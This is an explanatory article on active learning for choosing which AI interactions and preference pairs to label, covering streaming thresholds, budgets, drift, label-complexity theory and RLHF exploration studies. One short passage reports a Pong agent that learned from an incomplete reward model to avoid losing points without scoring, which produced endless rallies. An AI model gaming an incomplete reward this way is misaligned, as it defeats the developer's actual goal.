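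| Mutual information (BALD) | An ensemble with probabilities | One prediction per member | Near-copies in a batch, unlearnable cases | Errors that all members share |
| Expected gradient length | Gradients for each possible label | One gradient per label | Toss-ups and inputs with large features | Confident errors on inputs of ordinary size |
| BADGE | Last-layer gradients and a pool | One small gradient, plus comparisons within the pool | Varied but unlearnable cases | Confident errors |
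| VeSSAL | Last-layer gradients and running totals | One small gradient and a matrix calculation | Varied but unlearnable cases | Confident errors |
| Distance to labelled data | A good embedding | One embedding and a search | Junk, isolated or in groups | Failures on familiar requests |
| Density-weighted novelty | A good embedding and a sample of traffic | One embedding and two searches | Junk in groups | Rare failures |

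## How does the system decide on the spot and keep to its budget?

The system can rank a day's interactions by score only after the day ends. To decide earlier, it needs a query rule that doesn't depend on what arrives next. The simplest such rule is to request a label whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

To label 2,000 of 1,000,000 interactions, the developer can set the threshold at the value that the top 0.2% of yesterday's scores exceeded. If today's traffic is like yesterday's, the number of interactions above the threshold will typically be off by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), or roughly 2%, and they will be almost the same ones that a ranking of the whole day would pick. The secretary problem is hard because the manager has only one post to fill, but with 2,000 posts a good cut-off does nearly as well as choosing after seeing every candidate.

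Changes in traffic cause trouble because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores, where a small shift greatly changes how many interactions pass. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 0.2% begins 2.88 standard deviations above the mean. If a new feature then brings in less familiar requests and every score rises by half a standard deviation, about 8,700 interactions will pass the threshold. If every score falls by the same amount, only about 370 will. Successful retraining can cause such a fall, since a model that has learned from its labels is less uncertain.

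A hard cap of 2,000 labels keeps the system within budget, but at 8,700 a day the labels run out after about five and a half hours, and interactions from users active later in the day go unlabeled. Using too few labels is harder to notice, because a day with few uncertain interactions looks like good news.

A developer without past scores can derive a threshold from the budget alone. The source code of scikit-activeml, a Python library for active learning, includes such a rule. With two possible labels and a budget of 10% of traffic, it requests a label when the model gives its most likely label a probability of 55% or less. This uses the whole budget only if the model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If the model's confidence is nearly always 95%, the rule would request very few labels.

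### A threshold that follows the spending

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Active Learning with Drifting Streaming Data*, proposed query rules for streams that change over time. One of them moves the threshold after each decision. In scikit-activeml's version, the system does the following for each interaction:

1. It checks its recent spending. It keeps a running total $u_t = \frac{w-1}{w}\,u_{t-1} + \ell_t$, where $\ell_t$ is 1 if it requested a label and 0 if it did not. The ratio $u/w$ estimates the share of roughly the last $w$ interactions that it labelled. If this share has reached the budget, the system lets the interaction pass and leaves the threshold alone.
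2. If there is budget left, it compares the model's confidence with the threshold $\theta$. When the confidence is lower, it requests a label and multiplies $\theta$ by $1-s$, which makes the rule stricter.
3. When the confidence is not lower, it lets the interaction pass and multiplies $\theta$ by $1+s$, which makes the rule looser.

The default settings are $w = 100$, $s = 0.01$ and a budget of 10%. Suppose that the system has sent 9% of recent requests for labeling and the threshold is 0.600 when a surge of unfamiliar requests begins, all with a confidence of 0.55.

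| Interaction | Spending estimate | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.600 | Label |
| 2 | 9.9% | 0.594 | Label |
| 3 | 10.8% | 0.588 | Pass, over budget |
| 4–10 | 10.7%, falling to 10.1% | 0.588 | Pass, over budget |
| 11 | Just under 10% | 0.588 | Label |
| 12 | 10.9% | 0.582 | Pass, over budget |

The system goes on labelling about one interaction in ten, and each label lowers the threshold by 1%. By the 69th interaction it has labelled nine, and the threshold is 0.548, just below the confidence of the surge. With a fixed threshold of 0.600, it would have labelled all 69. After that the threshold stays close to 0.55, so a request with a confidence of 0.50 qualifies whenever there is budget left, while those in the surge qualify only some of the time. When the surge ends and confidence returns to 0.90, no interaction qualifies until the threshold catches up. It rises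 by 1% with each interaction that goes unlabelled while there is budget left, and labelling resumes after about 50 of them.

These defaults suit a budget of 10% much better than one of 0.2%. With a window of 100, a single label adds one percentage point to the spending estimate, which then takes about 180 interactions to fall back below 0.2%. The system would label about 5,500 interactions per million instead of the budgeted 2,000. A window of 100,000 almost removes the error.

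The equal steps up and down are a bigger problem. They balance only when about half of the interactions that reach the second step qualify for a label. The system therefore relies mostly on the spending check to stay within budget, and it tends to label the first fairly uncertain interaction after each pause rather than the day's most uncertain ones, which the developer wanted. Making the upward step 499 times smaller than the downward step moves the balance point to one in 500, which matches the budget, but the threshold then recovers more slowly. After the surge in the example, it would need about 25,000 interactions to climb back to 0.90, or 36 minutes at a million interactions a day.

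### Querying at random, with a bias

A threshold gives an interaction just on the wrong side of it no chance of a label. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, replaced the cut-off with a query probability:

$$P(\text{query}) = \frac{b}{b + |\text{margin}|}.$$

The margin here is the raw output of a linear classifier, not the gap between two probabilities as in uncertainty sampling. Its sign gives the predicted label, and its distance from zero shows how confident the classifier is. With $b = 1$, the system always requests a label when the margin is 0, half the time when it is 1, one time in ten when it is 9 and one time in a hundred when it is 99. The system therefore checks even very confident predictions occasionally. The rule also has a proven limit on the expected number of mistakes, which holds for any sequence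 of inputs.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested the rule on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a separate yes-or-no task for each of the 50 most common topics. They used the Perceptron, a simple linear classifier that adjusts its weights only when it makes a mistake. At labelling rates from 29% to 72%, the rule clearly beat random selection of the same number of stories, but its advantage shrank as the rate rose. Reaching the same accuracy target took labels for about 60% of the stories with the Perceptron, but only about 9% with a version that also tracked how the inputs varied.

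The rule doesn't keep to a budget, because the number of labels depends on the margins as well as on $b$. The plain Perceptron used labels for 60% of the stories with $b = 1$ and 29% with $b = 0.25$, while the other version needed $b = 0.168$ to reach 60%. If every margin were about 10, a budget of 0.2% would require $b$ to be about 0.02, and the developer would have to raise $b$ in proportion if the margins grew during training. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also tried adjusting $b$ automatically, but to reduce mistakes rather than to meet a budget. This version needed labels for about 74% of the stories, and they considered its practical use fairly limited.

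### Filling an exact quota

Weighted reservoir sampling combines random selection with an exact number of labels. The developer gives each interaction a weight $w$, which may be its score, and the system draws a number $U$ at random between 0 and 1 and computes a key:

$$\text{key} = \frac{-\ln U}{w}.$$

The system keeps the $m$ interactions with the smallest keys. Each key is like a random finishing time in a race. On average, an interaction with weight 10 takes a tenth as long as one with weight 1, so it usually, but not always, finishes earlier.

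Suppose that three interactions arrive and there is budget for two labels.

| Interaction | Weight | $U$ | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| C | 10 | 0.20 | 0.161 |

A and B fill the two places. C then arrives with a smaller key than B and replaces it, so the developer labels A and C. A was selected despite having the lowest weight because it drew a high $U$. The system never needs to store more than $m$ interactions, and once the reservoir is full, its largest key serves as a moving threshold, as *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams* (2019) describes. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (2010) explains how a single random draw can determine how many interactions to skip before the next one enters, so the system doesn't need a draw for every arrival.

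An item's chance of selection is not exactly proportional to its weight. *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024) corrects this common misunderstanding. In the three-item example, C has ten times A's weight but less than three times its chance of selection (97% against 35%), because C cannot take both places and A often gets the second. The discrepancy is small when the reservoir holds only a small part of the stream.

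In the system with 1,000,000 interactions a day, 10,000 are flagged. If flagged interactions have a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1, a quota of 2,000 gives each flagged interaction a 9.8% chance of being labeled and each of the others a 0.1% chance. The developer would label about 980 flagged interactions and 1,020 others. These figures approximate each interaction's chance as $1 - e^{-w\tau}$, where $w$ is its weight and $\tau$ is the largest key kept. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest fills a daily quota this way and stores $\tau$ so that it can correct for the unequal chances later.

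Reservoir sampling reads the stream only once, but a later arrival can replace an earlier one, so its choices aren't final until the stream ends. If the developer sent each interaction to a labeller as soon as it entered the reservoir, it would pay for far more than 2,000 labels. With equal weights, a reservoir of size $m$ and a stream of $N$ interactions, the expected number of entries is about $m(1 + \ln(N/m))$, or about 14,400 here. A developer who needs labels sooner can fill a separate reservoir of about 83 interactions each hour.

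### Drift that the scores don't register

An adjustable threshold responds to changes in the scores, but the correct answers can change while the scores stay the same. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period and its AI assistant keeps quoting the old one. Customers ask the same questions as before and the assistant answers just as confidently, so neither uncertainty nor novelty rises. *A Novel Sampling Strategy for Active Learning over Evolving Stream Data* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) calls this true drift, as opposed to virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. *A Bi-Criteria Active Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Data Streams* (Mohamad, Bouchachia and Sayed-Mouchaweh, 2016) notes that uncertainty sampling may miss drift far from the boundary between labels because it requests few labels there.

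A random slice, which is a part of the budget spent on interactions chosen at random regardless of their scores, can catch such changes. Another of Zliobaite and colleagues' rules randomly splits the stream in two, then uses random selection on one part and uncertainty sampling on the other. The randomly sampled part is half of the stream in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and a tenth by default in scikit-activeml.

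If the developer uses 200 of its 2,000 daily labels on randomly chosen interactions and wrong refund answers make up 2% of traffic, it will find four a day on average and has a 98% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, it will find one about every five days on average. The random sample also gives an error rate that the developer can compare from one day to the next. The error rate among the other labels can't be compared this way because it changes whenever the threshold moves, even if the system hasn't changed.

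Both versions of the split rule apply the same budget check to random labels and scored ones. A surge of uncertain interactions can therefore use up the budget and stop the random labels too, just when traffic is changing. Giving the random labels their own quota prevents this.

Mohamad and colleagues object that random selection wastes labels and doesn't adapt after a drift. Their own method favours uncertain cases in dense parts of the data and gives extra weight to areas where new labels reveal drift. It outperformed the randomised approach on their benchmarks. Their objection is convincing about how to respond to a known drift, but weaker as an argument against using random labels to detect one, because a method that favours dense areas can miss a change that affects only unusual requests. A developer can use the random labels to find the change, then move part of the remaining budget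 to the affected requests. Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, also consider a fixed budget a limitation under drift and adjust it as the stream changes.

### Labels that arrive late

Experts may take days to return a label, and the model's scores don't change until someone retrains it, so the system keeps requesting labels for a problem its labellers are already working on. Suppose the budget is 2,000 labels a day, each label takes two days, and an update causes 3,000 nearly identical failures a day, all with the highest scores. The system could request 4,000 labels for this one fault before the first came back. An adjustable threshold wouldn't prevent this, because it limits how many interactions the system sends for labelling, not how similar they are.

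Pham and Kottke argue in *Stream-based active learning for sliding windows under the influence of verification latency* that the usual methods misjudge a label's value when labels arrive late. These methods base the value on the labelled data available now, but by the time the label arrives, other labels will have come in and some of the current data will be out of date. Pham and Kottke's method estimates which data the model will have when the label arrives, by dropping the data that will have expired and simulating the labels still on their way. This improved existing query rules whether the delay was constant or varied, but the method requires knowing in advance when each label will arrive.

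Simulating pending labels for a large neural network would require retraining it repeatedly. A system that uses a novelty score can avoid this by treating an interaction as labelled as soon as it requests the label, which immediately reduces the distance from the next similar interaction to the labelled data. VeSSAL does much the same with gradients. This approach doesn't work for entropy or ensemble disagreement, because they depend on predictions that only retraining changes. For those scores, the developer can instead limit the number of pending requests for each group of similar interactions.

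### Deciding now or at the end of the day

Most developers of AI systems log at least some of their traffic, so they could wait and choose from the whole day's interactions. This keeps exactly to the budget without a threshold. It also lets them remove near-copies and use methods that need a pool, such as BADGE. Cacciarelli and Kulahci recommend choosing from a window when data arrive in large quantities and decisions have no tight time limit.

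Selecting in batches adds delay. Mohamad and colleagues note that a learner that works in batches can't use the newest examples until the batch is complete, so it responds to drift later. They also cite a comparison in which the two approaches were about equally accurate, but the batches needed more computing resources. With nightly selection, an interaction waits half a day on average, which matters little if experts take two days to label it and the next retraining is weeks away. The wait matters more for a system like Cursor's, which can get a new version every five hours, but hourly batches would remove most of that delay.

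The system has to decide on the spot whether to label an interaction if something the label requires will soon be gone. To ask a user which of two responses is better, it must generate the second response while the user is still there. If an agent has acted on a live website, an expert may be unable to judge the result after the site changes. Privacy rules may also forbid the developer to store most conversations, and gradients are often too large to log for every interaction. If the developer is allowed to store a small share of traffic, it can decide in two stages, for example by using a loose threshold to save 20,000 interactions during the day and carefully choosing 2,000 of them to label at night.

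## How many labels can selection save in theory?

The standard theory assumes that interactions arrive independently from one distribution, which rules out drift and users who choose inputs to mislead the query rule. Under that assumption, selection can save a very large number of labels. The simplest example is learning a threshold.

Suppose an assistant fails on every request longer than some limit and on no shorter request, but the developer doesn't know the limit. The developer wants a failure classifier that is wrong on at most 0.1% of requests. Each request's position on a line from 0 to 1 is the share of traffic shorter than it. If the developer labels 1,000 random requests, the longest success and the shortest failure among them will be about 0.002 apart on average. A threshold midway between them will then be wrong on at most about 0.1% of traffic.

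Binary search needs only about 10 labels. The developer first labels a request at position 0.5. If it is a failure, the limit must lie below 0.5, so the developer next labels one at 0.25. Each label halves the stretch that could contain the limit, so 10 labels narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line.

Label complexity is the number of labels needed to reach a given error rate. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that learning a threshold to an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels when examples are chosen at random and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when they are chosen by binary search. Theorists call this an exponential saving, and the gap widens as the target error rate falls. For an error rate of 0.001%, random selection needs about 100,000 labels and binary search about 17.

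### Labelling only where the answer is open

A developer can't make a request of the right length appear in a live stream. CAL, an algorithm named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who proposed it, gets nearly the same saving by waiting for useful requests to arrive. These are requests in the region of uncertainty, where the hypotheses (rules the learner could adopt) that fit every label so far don't all agree on the answer. CAL has only these requests labeled, and for the rest it fills in the answer that the hypotheses share.

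If the labels are noise-free and one of the hypotheses is correct, the filled-in answers are always right. After 1,000 interactions, CAL therefore has the same information as if all 1,000 had been labeled. In the threshold example, it needs a label only when a request's length falls between the longest known success and the shortest known failure. After $k$ requests, that gap averages about $2/k$ of traffic, so the next request has about a $2/k$ chance of needing a label. Adding up these chances over 1,000 requests gives about 14 labels, and the other 986 requests cost the developer almost nothing.

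For other kinds of hypotheses, the cost depends on how fast the region of uncertainty shrinks, as *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. Let $h^*$ be the correct rule and $B(r)$ the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of traffic. The coefficient is

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P\big(x : \text{some } h \in B(r) \text{ disagrees with } h^* \text{ on } x\big)}{r}.$$

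Each hypothesis in $B(r)$ is nearly correct, but different hypotheses may be wrong in different places. The numerator is the share of traffic on which at least one of them is wrong. For thresholds, $B(r)$ contains every limit within $r$ of the true one on either side. Their errors together cover a stretch of length $2r$, so $\theta = 2$.

The bound on CAL's labels also uses the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how flexible the hypotheses are. It is the largest number of interactions to which they can assign every possible combination of labels, and for thresholds it is 1. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the argument has three steps:

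- After $k$ interactions, any hypothesis that still fits has an error rate of at most about $d/k$.
- The remaining hypotheses therefore disagree on at most about $\theta d/k$ of traffic, which is the chance that the next interaction needs a label.
- Reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon$ interactions, and adding up the chances over all of them gives about $\theta d \ln(d/\varepsilon)$ labels.

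Random selection needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels, one for each interaction, so the saving is large when $\theta$ is small, as it is in some cases. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) study a method that weights each label by the inverse of its query probability. They show that a version of the coefficient grows no faster than the square root of the number of dimensions for linear classifiers with data spread evenly over a sphere. With 100 dimensions and a target of 0.1%, a coefficient of 10 gives about 11,500 labels instead of 100,000.

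### The first case of a rare failure

Suppose the assistant fails only on requests whose length falls within one narrow band, and nobody suspects that the band exists. Each possible band that covers a share $r$ of traffic is a hypothesis that differs from "no failures" on only that share. But the possible bands together cover every length, so for any request, at least one of these hypotheses predicts a failure, and the coefficient grows without limit as $r$ shrinks. A label of "no failure" rules out only the bands that contain that one request. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) recounts Dasgupta's 2005 result that selection has essentially no advantage over random labels for such hypotheses in the worst case.

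The 495 unflagged failures in the earlier example, 1 in 2,000 of the unflagged interactions, are in this position. If they could be any 495 of those interactions, every order of labelling takes about 2,000 labels on average to reach the first one, which is a full day's budget. If they all lie in one band, never labelling two requests that are close together only halves that average. Labelling 200 random interactions a day from all traffic would take about ten days to reach one of these failures.

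A rule can do better only if it has information about where the failures are. In the example, the score gives this information only for the flagged interactions, where finding the first failure takes about 10 labels.

Once the developer has found one failure in the band, binary search can locate each edge to within a tenth of the band's width with about 15 labels, because each edge is a threshold. This reconciles the counterexample with a more optimistic theorem. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) proved that without noise, and for all but trivial problems, any method that learns from random labels can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels once the target error rate is low enough. For a target of 1 error in 200,000, random selection needs roughly 200,000 labels, while a selective method needs about 2,000 to find the band and a few dozen to measure it. For a target of 1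 error in 2,000, selection saves nothing, because a classifier that always predicts "no failure" meets the target without any labels. An overall error rate is therefore a poor target for a developer who is worried about rare failures.

Hanneke and Yang measure how exposed a set of hypotheses is to this problem with its star number, the largest disagreement coefficient that any distribution of traffic can produce. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for bands of any length. If every possible band covers at least a fraction $w$ of the line, it falls to about $2/w$, or about 20 when $w$ is a tenth. The star number is also infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features, so the almost ninefold saving for the sphere above depends on traffic being spread evenly, and other traffic could remove it.

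### The limit that noise sets

In practice, labellers make mistakes and disagree, and the available models may not be able to represent the correct rule. Even the best available model then has some error rate $\eta$, and the goal is to find a model whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$. A single wrong label can make CAL permanently discard the best model. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that algorithms like this may never reach the best model, even with unlimited labels.

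Better algorithms avoid that failure, but no algorithm can keep the exponential saving in every case. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that any active method needs on the order of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$, while random selection needs on the order of $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$ labels. In the worst case, selection therefore reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about $1/\eta$.

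Their proof shows where the factor comes from. Take $\eta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$. In the hardest case, 97.6% of traffic is of one kind, and its label is obvious. The other 2.4% consists of several kinds of interaction on which the labels split about 58 to 42, and the learner doesn't know which label is the more common one for each kind. Finding out takes on the order of 144 labels per kind, however the learner chooses them. An active learner can give all its labels to these kinds, but random selection spends 97.6% of them on interactions whose label is obvious, so it needs about 42 times as many. (The theory ignores constant factors, so 42 counts as agreeing with $1/\eta = 100$.)

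The table gives the orders of magnitude for a threshold and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved their bound for noise up to 25%, and Hanneke and Yang's version also covers the last row.

| Error rate of the best model | Random labels | Chosen labels, worst case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100-fold |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold |
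| 30% | 300,000 | 90,000 | 3-fold |

The top two rows show the same saving only because of the chosen $\varepsilon$. If the developer makes $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller, binary search without noise needs three or four more labels. With noise, both methods need 100 times as many labels, so the saving does not change.

For years it was unclear whether selection could achieve a saving of $1/\eta$ for every set of hypotheses, because the general guarantees contained an extra factor such as the disagreement coefficient. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the leading term. Some lower-order terms can't be removed, though. Hanneke and Yang prove that when the star number is infinite, the worst case also requires about $1/\varepsilon$ labels to look for an unsuspected band. At 1% noise and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this adds about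 1,000 labels to the 100 in the table and cuts the saving to about 10-fold.

### Why the kind of noise matters

These limits describe the worst case, in which the noise is concentrated on interactions whose labels are close to 50/50. If instead every label has the same 30% chance of being wrong and the correct rule is among the hypotheses, the best model still has a 30% error rate, but the exponential saving returns. A learner can label several similar interactions, take the majority answer, and continue the search as before. Hanneke and Yang show that if each label has at most a chance $\beta$ of being wrong, the noise multiplies the number of labels needed by about $1/(1-2\beta)^2$, leaving out logarithmic factors. This factor is about 6 for $\beta = 30\%$ and 100 for $\beta = 45\%$.

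For preference labels, the rate at which two labellers disagree is easy to measure, but it doesn't determine how much selection can save. Suppose two labellers disagree on 30% of pairs. If opinion splits 82 to 18 on every pair, the best reward model has an error rate of 18%, and noise multiplies the number of labels an exponentially efficient search needs by only about 2.5. If instead 40% of pairs are unanimous and the other 60% are nearly toss-ups, the best model's error rate is about 30%, and selection reduces the number of labels needed about threefold in the worst case. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to collect several labels for each pair in a sample and look at how the splits vary.

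The Bradley–Terry formula suggests that real preferences lie somewhere in between. If reward differences are spread smoothly around zero, the share of pairs within a small distance of 50–50 is proportional to that distance. Hanneke and Yang analyse a family of noise conditions, called Tsybakov noise, that includes this case. Random selection then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$ labels and active selection $1/\varepsilon$, which is about 10 times fewer at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 32 times fewer at 0.1%. Their algorithm achieves this partly by limiting how many labels it uses on very noisy interactions. The result assumes that the reward model can represent the true preferences. According to Kääriäinen's results, if a model can't represent the correct rule, the worst case is as bad as with noisy labels, even when the labels have no noise.

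Letting the classifier abstain also avoids using labels on interactions where either answer is almost equally likely. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, give the example of a single kind of interaction whose label is "failure" with a probability of either 50.1% or 49.9%. Finding out which takes on the order of a million labels. If an abstention counts as 0.49 errors, slightly less than a random guess, the classifier does better by abstaining than by giving either answer, and it needs no labels to do so. They prove that allowing abstention restores the exponential saving whenever the disagreement coefficient is bounded, even if no available model is correct.

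The drawback is a factor of $1/p^2$ in the bound, where $p$ is how far the penalty for abstaining falls below 0.5, the expected penalty for a random guess. This factor is 100 when the penalty for abstaining is 0.40, and 10,000 when it is 0.49. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) presents an algorithm that abstains only on interactions whose label is close to a coin flip, which also keeps it from favoring noisy interactions when choosing what to label. Abstaining makes sense for a failure classifier that can pass doubtful cases to a person, but it is less useful for a reward model that must score every response during training.

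### A guarantee for preference labels

Worst-case bounds treat every problem as if it were the hardest one. Zhao and Jun instead give a guarantee for preference learning that depends on the pairs the developer actually has. Each pair of responses has a vector of features $z$, and the true reward difference is $z^\top\theta^*$ for an unknown list of weights $\theta^*$. (This $\theta^*$ has nothing to do with the disagreement coefficient.) The goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed collection. The main term in the number of labels is

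$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives, and $H(\lambda)$ measures the information an average label then carries about the weights. With $n$ labels, the variance of a pair's estimated reward difference is about the numerator divided by $n$. The estimate becomes reliable when its variance is well below the square of the true difference, so the fraction is roughly the number of labels the pair requires. The formula gives this number for the pair that requires the most labels, when the labels are divided to make that number as small as possible.

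Nobody knows $\theta^*$ in advance, so the algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose winner is already clear, and allocates the next labels to settle the rest. At the end it labels all the chosen pairs again, because its formula for the confidence intervals isn't valid when earlier answers have influenced the selection. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. If no pair is more one-sided than about 95 to 5, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the corresponding term in the lower bound.

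The guarantee is near-optimal only in its main term, and it is of little practical use for a large model. Before the rounds begin, the algorithm needs a number of warm-up labels that grows with the square of the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. With that many features, the formula gives more than 20 billion warm-up labels.

Zhao and Jun's simpler greedy method has no such warm-up. It scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated reward difference, then labels the pair with the highest score. The two pairs compared earlier, with intervals from 1 to 5 and from −0.3 to 0.5, score −1 and 0.3.

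They compare the greedy method with one that chooses pairs by uncertainty alone, in an example with $d$ unrelated pairs. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number $\Delta$. The uncertainty-based method labels all the pairs about equally often, so it needs on the order of $d/\Delta^2$ labels, while the greedy method needs $d + 1/\Delta^2$. With 100 pairs and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200. But the whole saving comes from requiring the right answer on the one pair that labellers split 52.5 to 47.5. Getting that pair wrong would lower the model's overall agreement with labellers by 0.05 percentage points. A developer who could accept that would need far fewer labels with either method.

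The greedy method also did well on real preferences. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained only a linear reward model on fixed features from a small language model, Gemma 2. Labels came in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. A method designed only to reduce overall uncertainty about the weights did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy method.

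In a second test, the trained reward models chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy method beat every alternative at all three label budgets, though some differences were within the margin of error. Its lead was largest over selective sampling, the only competitor designed for streams. Selective sampling goes through the pairs in random order and labels the first one whose winner is still uncertain, which is close to CAL's test. The greedy method compares all the pairs and labels the one whose winner is most uncertain, so part of its advantage comes from having a pool to choose from.

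On artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 close ones, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It used most of its labels on the close pairs, which all varied in nearly the same direction, and learned too little about other directions to be confident of the winner in many easy pairs. A practical version of the round-based algorithm settled the most pairs at both budgets, about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. The proven guarantee doesn't cover this version, because it used only 75 warm-up labels and kept all its earlier labels instead of collecting them again.

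## How many labels has selection saved in preference learning?

Reported savings in experiments with language models range from a third to nine-tenths of the preference labels. The largest savings come from simulations in which a reward model, instead of a person, supplied the labels. Those studies also selected only which two responses to compare and took the prompts in random order. A developer who can label 2,000 of a million daily interactions mainly has to choose which interactions to label, and the few studies that tested a similar choice found smaller savings.

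### Early tests on simulated robots

The 2017 study *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared labelling random pairs with labelling the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. The tests used 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and the disagreement rule selected from ten times as many pairs as the labeller would see. The results were mixed, and on some tasks the rule did worse than random choice.

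The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Any saving measured against a system that stopped collecting labels may therefore come from better timing rather than better selection.

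Later robotics studies found similar results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting by disagreement helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over choosing at random.

### Choosing two responses out of a hundred

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger benefit in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, so every method used responses from the same source and timing could not explain the difference. For each randomly drawn prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and the method picked two for a simulated labeller to compare. The baseline simply took two responses from the model.

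The best method, double Thompson sampling, looks for responses that might be the best of the hundred. With an ensemble of ten reward models, it works as follows:

1. It picks one member at random and takes that member's favourite response.
2. It picks a member at random again and takes its favourite.
3. If the two favourites are the same, it repeats the second step up to 30 times, then settles for a random response.

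If seven members rank response A first and three rank response B first, the labeller will almost certainly compare A with B. The method leaves out the other 98 responses, no matter how uncertain their order is.

The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated labeller then estimated how often a person would prefer that response to an ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000.

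This test suits the method well because success depended on recognising the very best responses, and a random pair has only about a 2% chance of including one from the top 1%. Two simulated labels for the same pair differed 38% of the time. In the worst case, where the reward model must predict every preference correctly, that noise would limit the saving to about three- or fourfold. The saving could exceed this limit here because the model only had to find a good response.

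An uncertain pair is not always worth comparing. Another method in the study, infomax, chose the pair for which the ensemble's predicted preferences varied most. It did very well at first, then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept gathering information about responses whether or not that information helped find the best ones. For instance, it could use labels on a response that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

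Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a different kind of rule can waste nearly all its labels. Their example is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The rule favours responses that might be much better than a reference response, and it chooses both responses in each comparison this way. If the reference is the good response, both poor ones remain uncertain relative to it, so the rule keeps comparing them with each other. Those comparisons give no information about how either poor response compares with the good one.

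There is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the model allows and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the system to its starting point. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 20, that is about 240 million comparisons. To avoid this, Li and Yan compare a response from the current version of the system with one from the previous version.

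### A tenfold saving on a larger model

The largest measured saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as a model trained offline in the standard way on 200,000. They measured performance by win rate, the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's.

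The system repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes the next 64 prompts from a randomly ordered list, and the current language model writes 16 responses to each.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads scores every response. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the system calculates how much the heads' predicted preferences vary, and it sends the pair with the highest variance to the labeller.
3. It updates the reward model and the heads on the 64 new labels.
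4. It updates the language model, using the reward model's predictions as the training signal.

The score in the second step is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{Z}\big[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two responses, and $Z$ runs over the 100 heads. Like mutual information, the variance is close to 0 for pairs that every head considers a toss-up.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label would teach the model almost nothing. A label would be more useful for the highest-variance pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", because it would show which answer is better.

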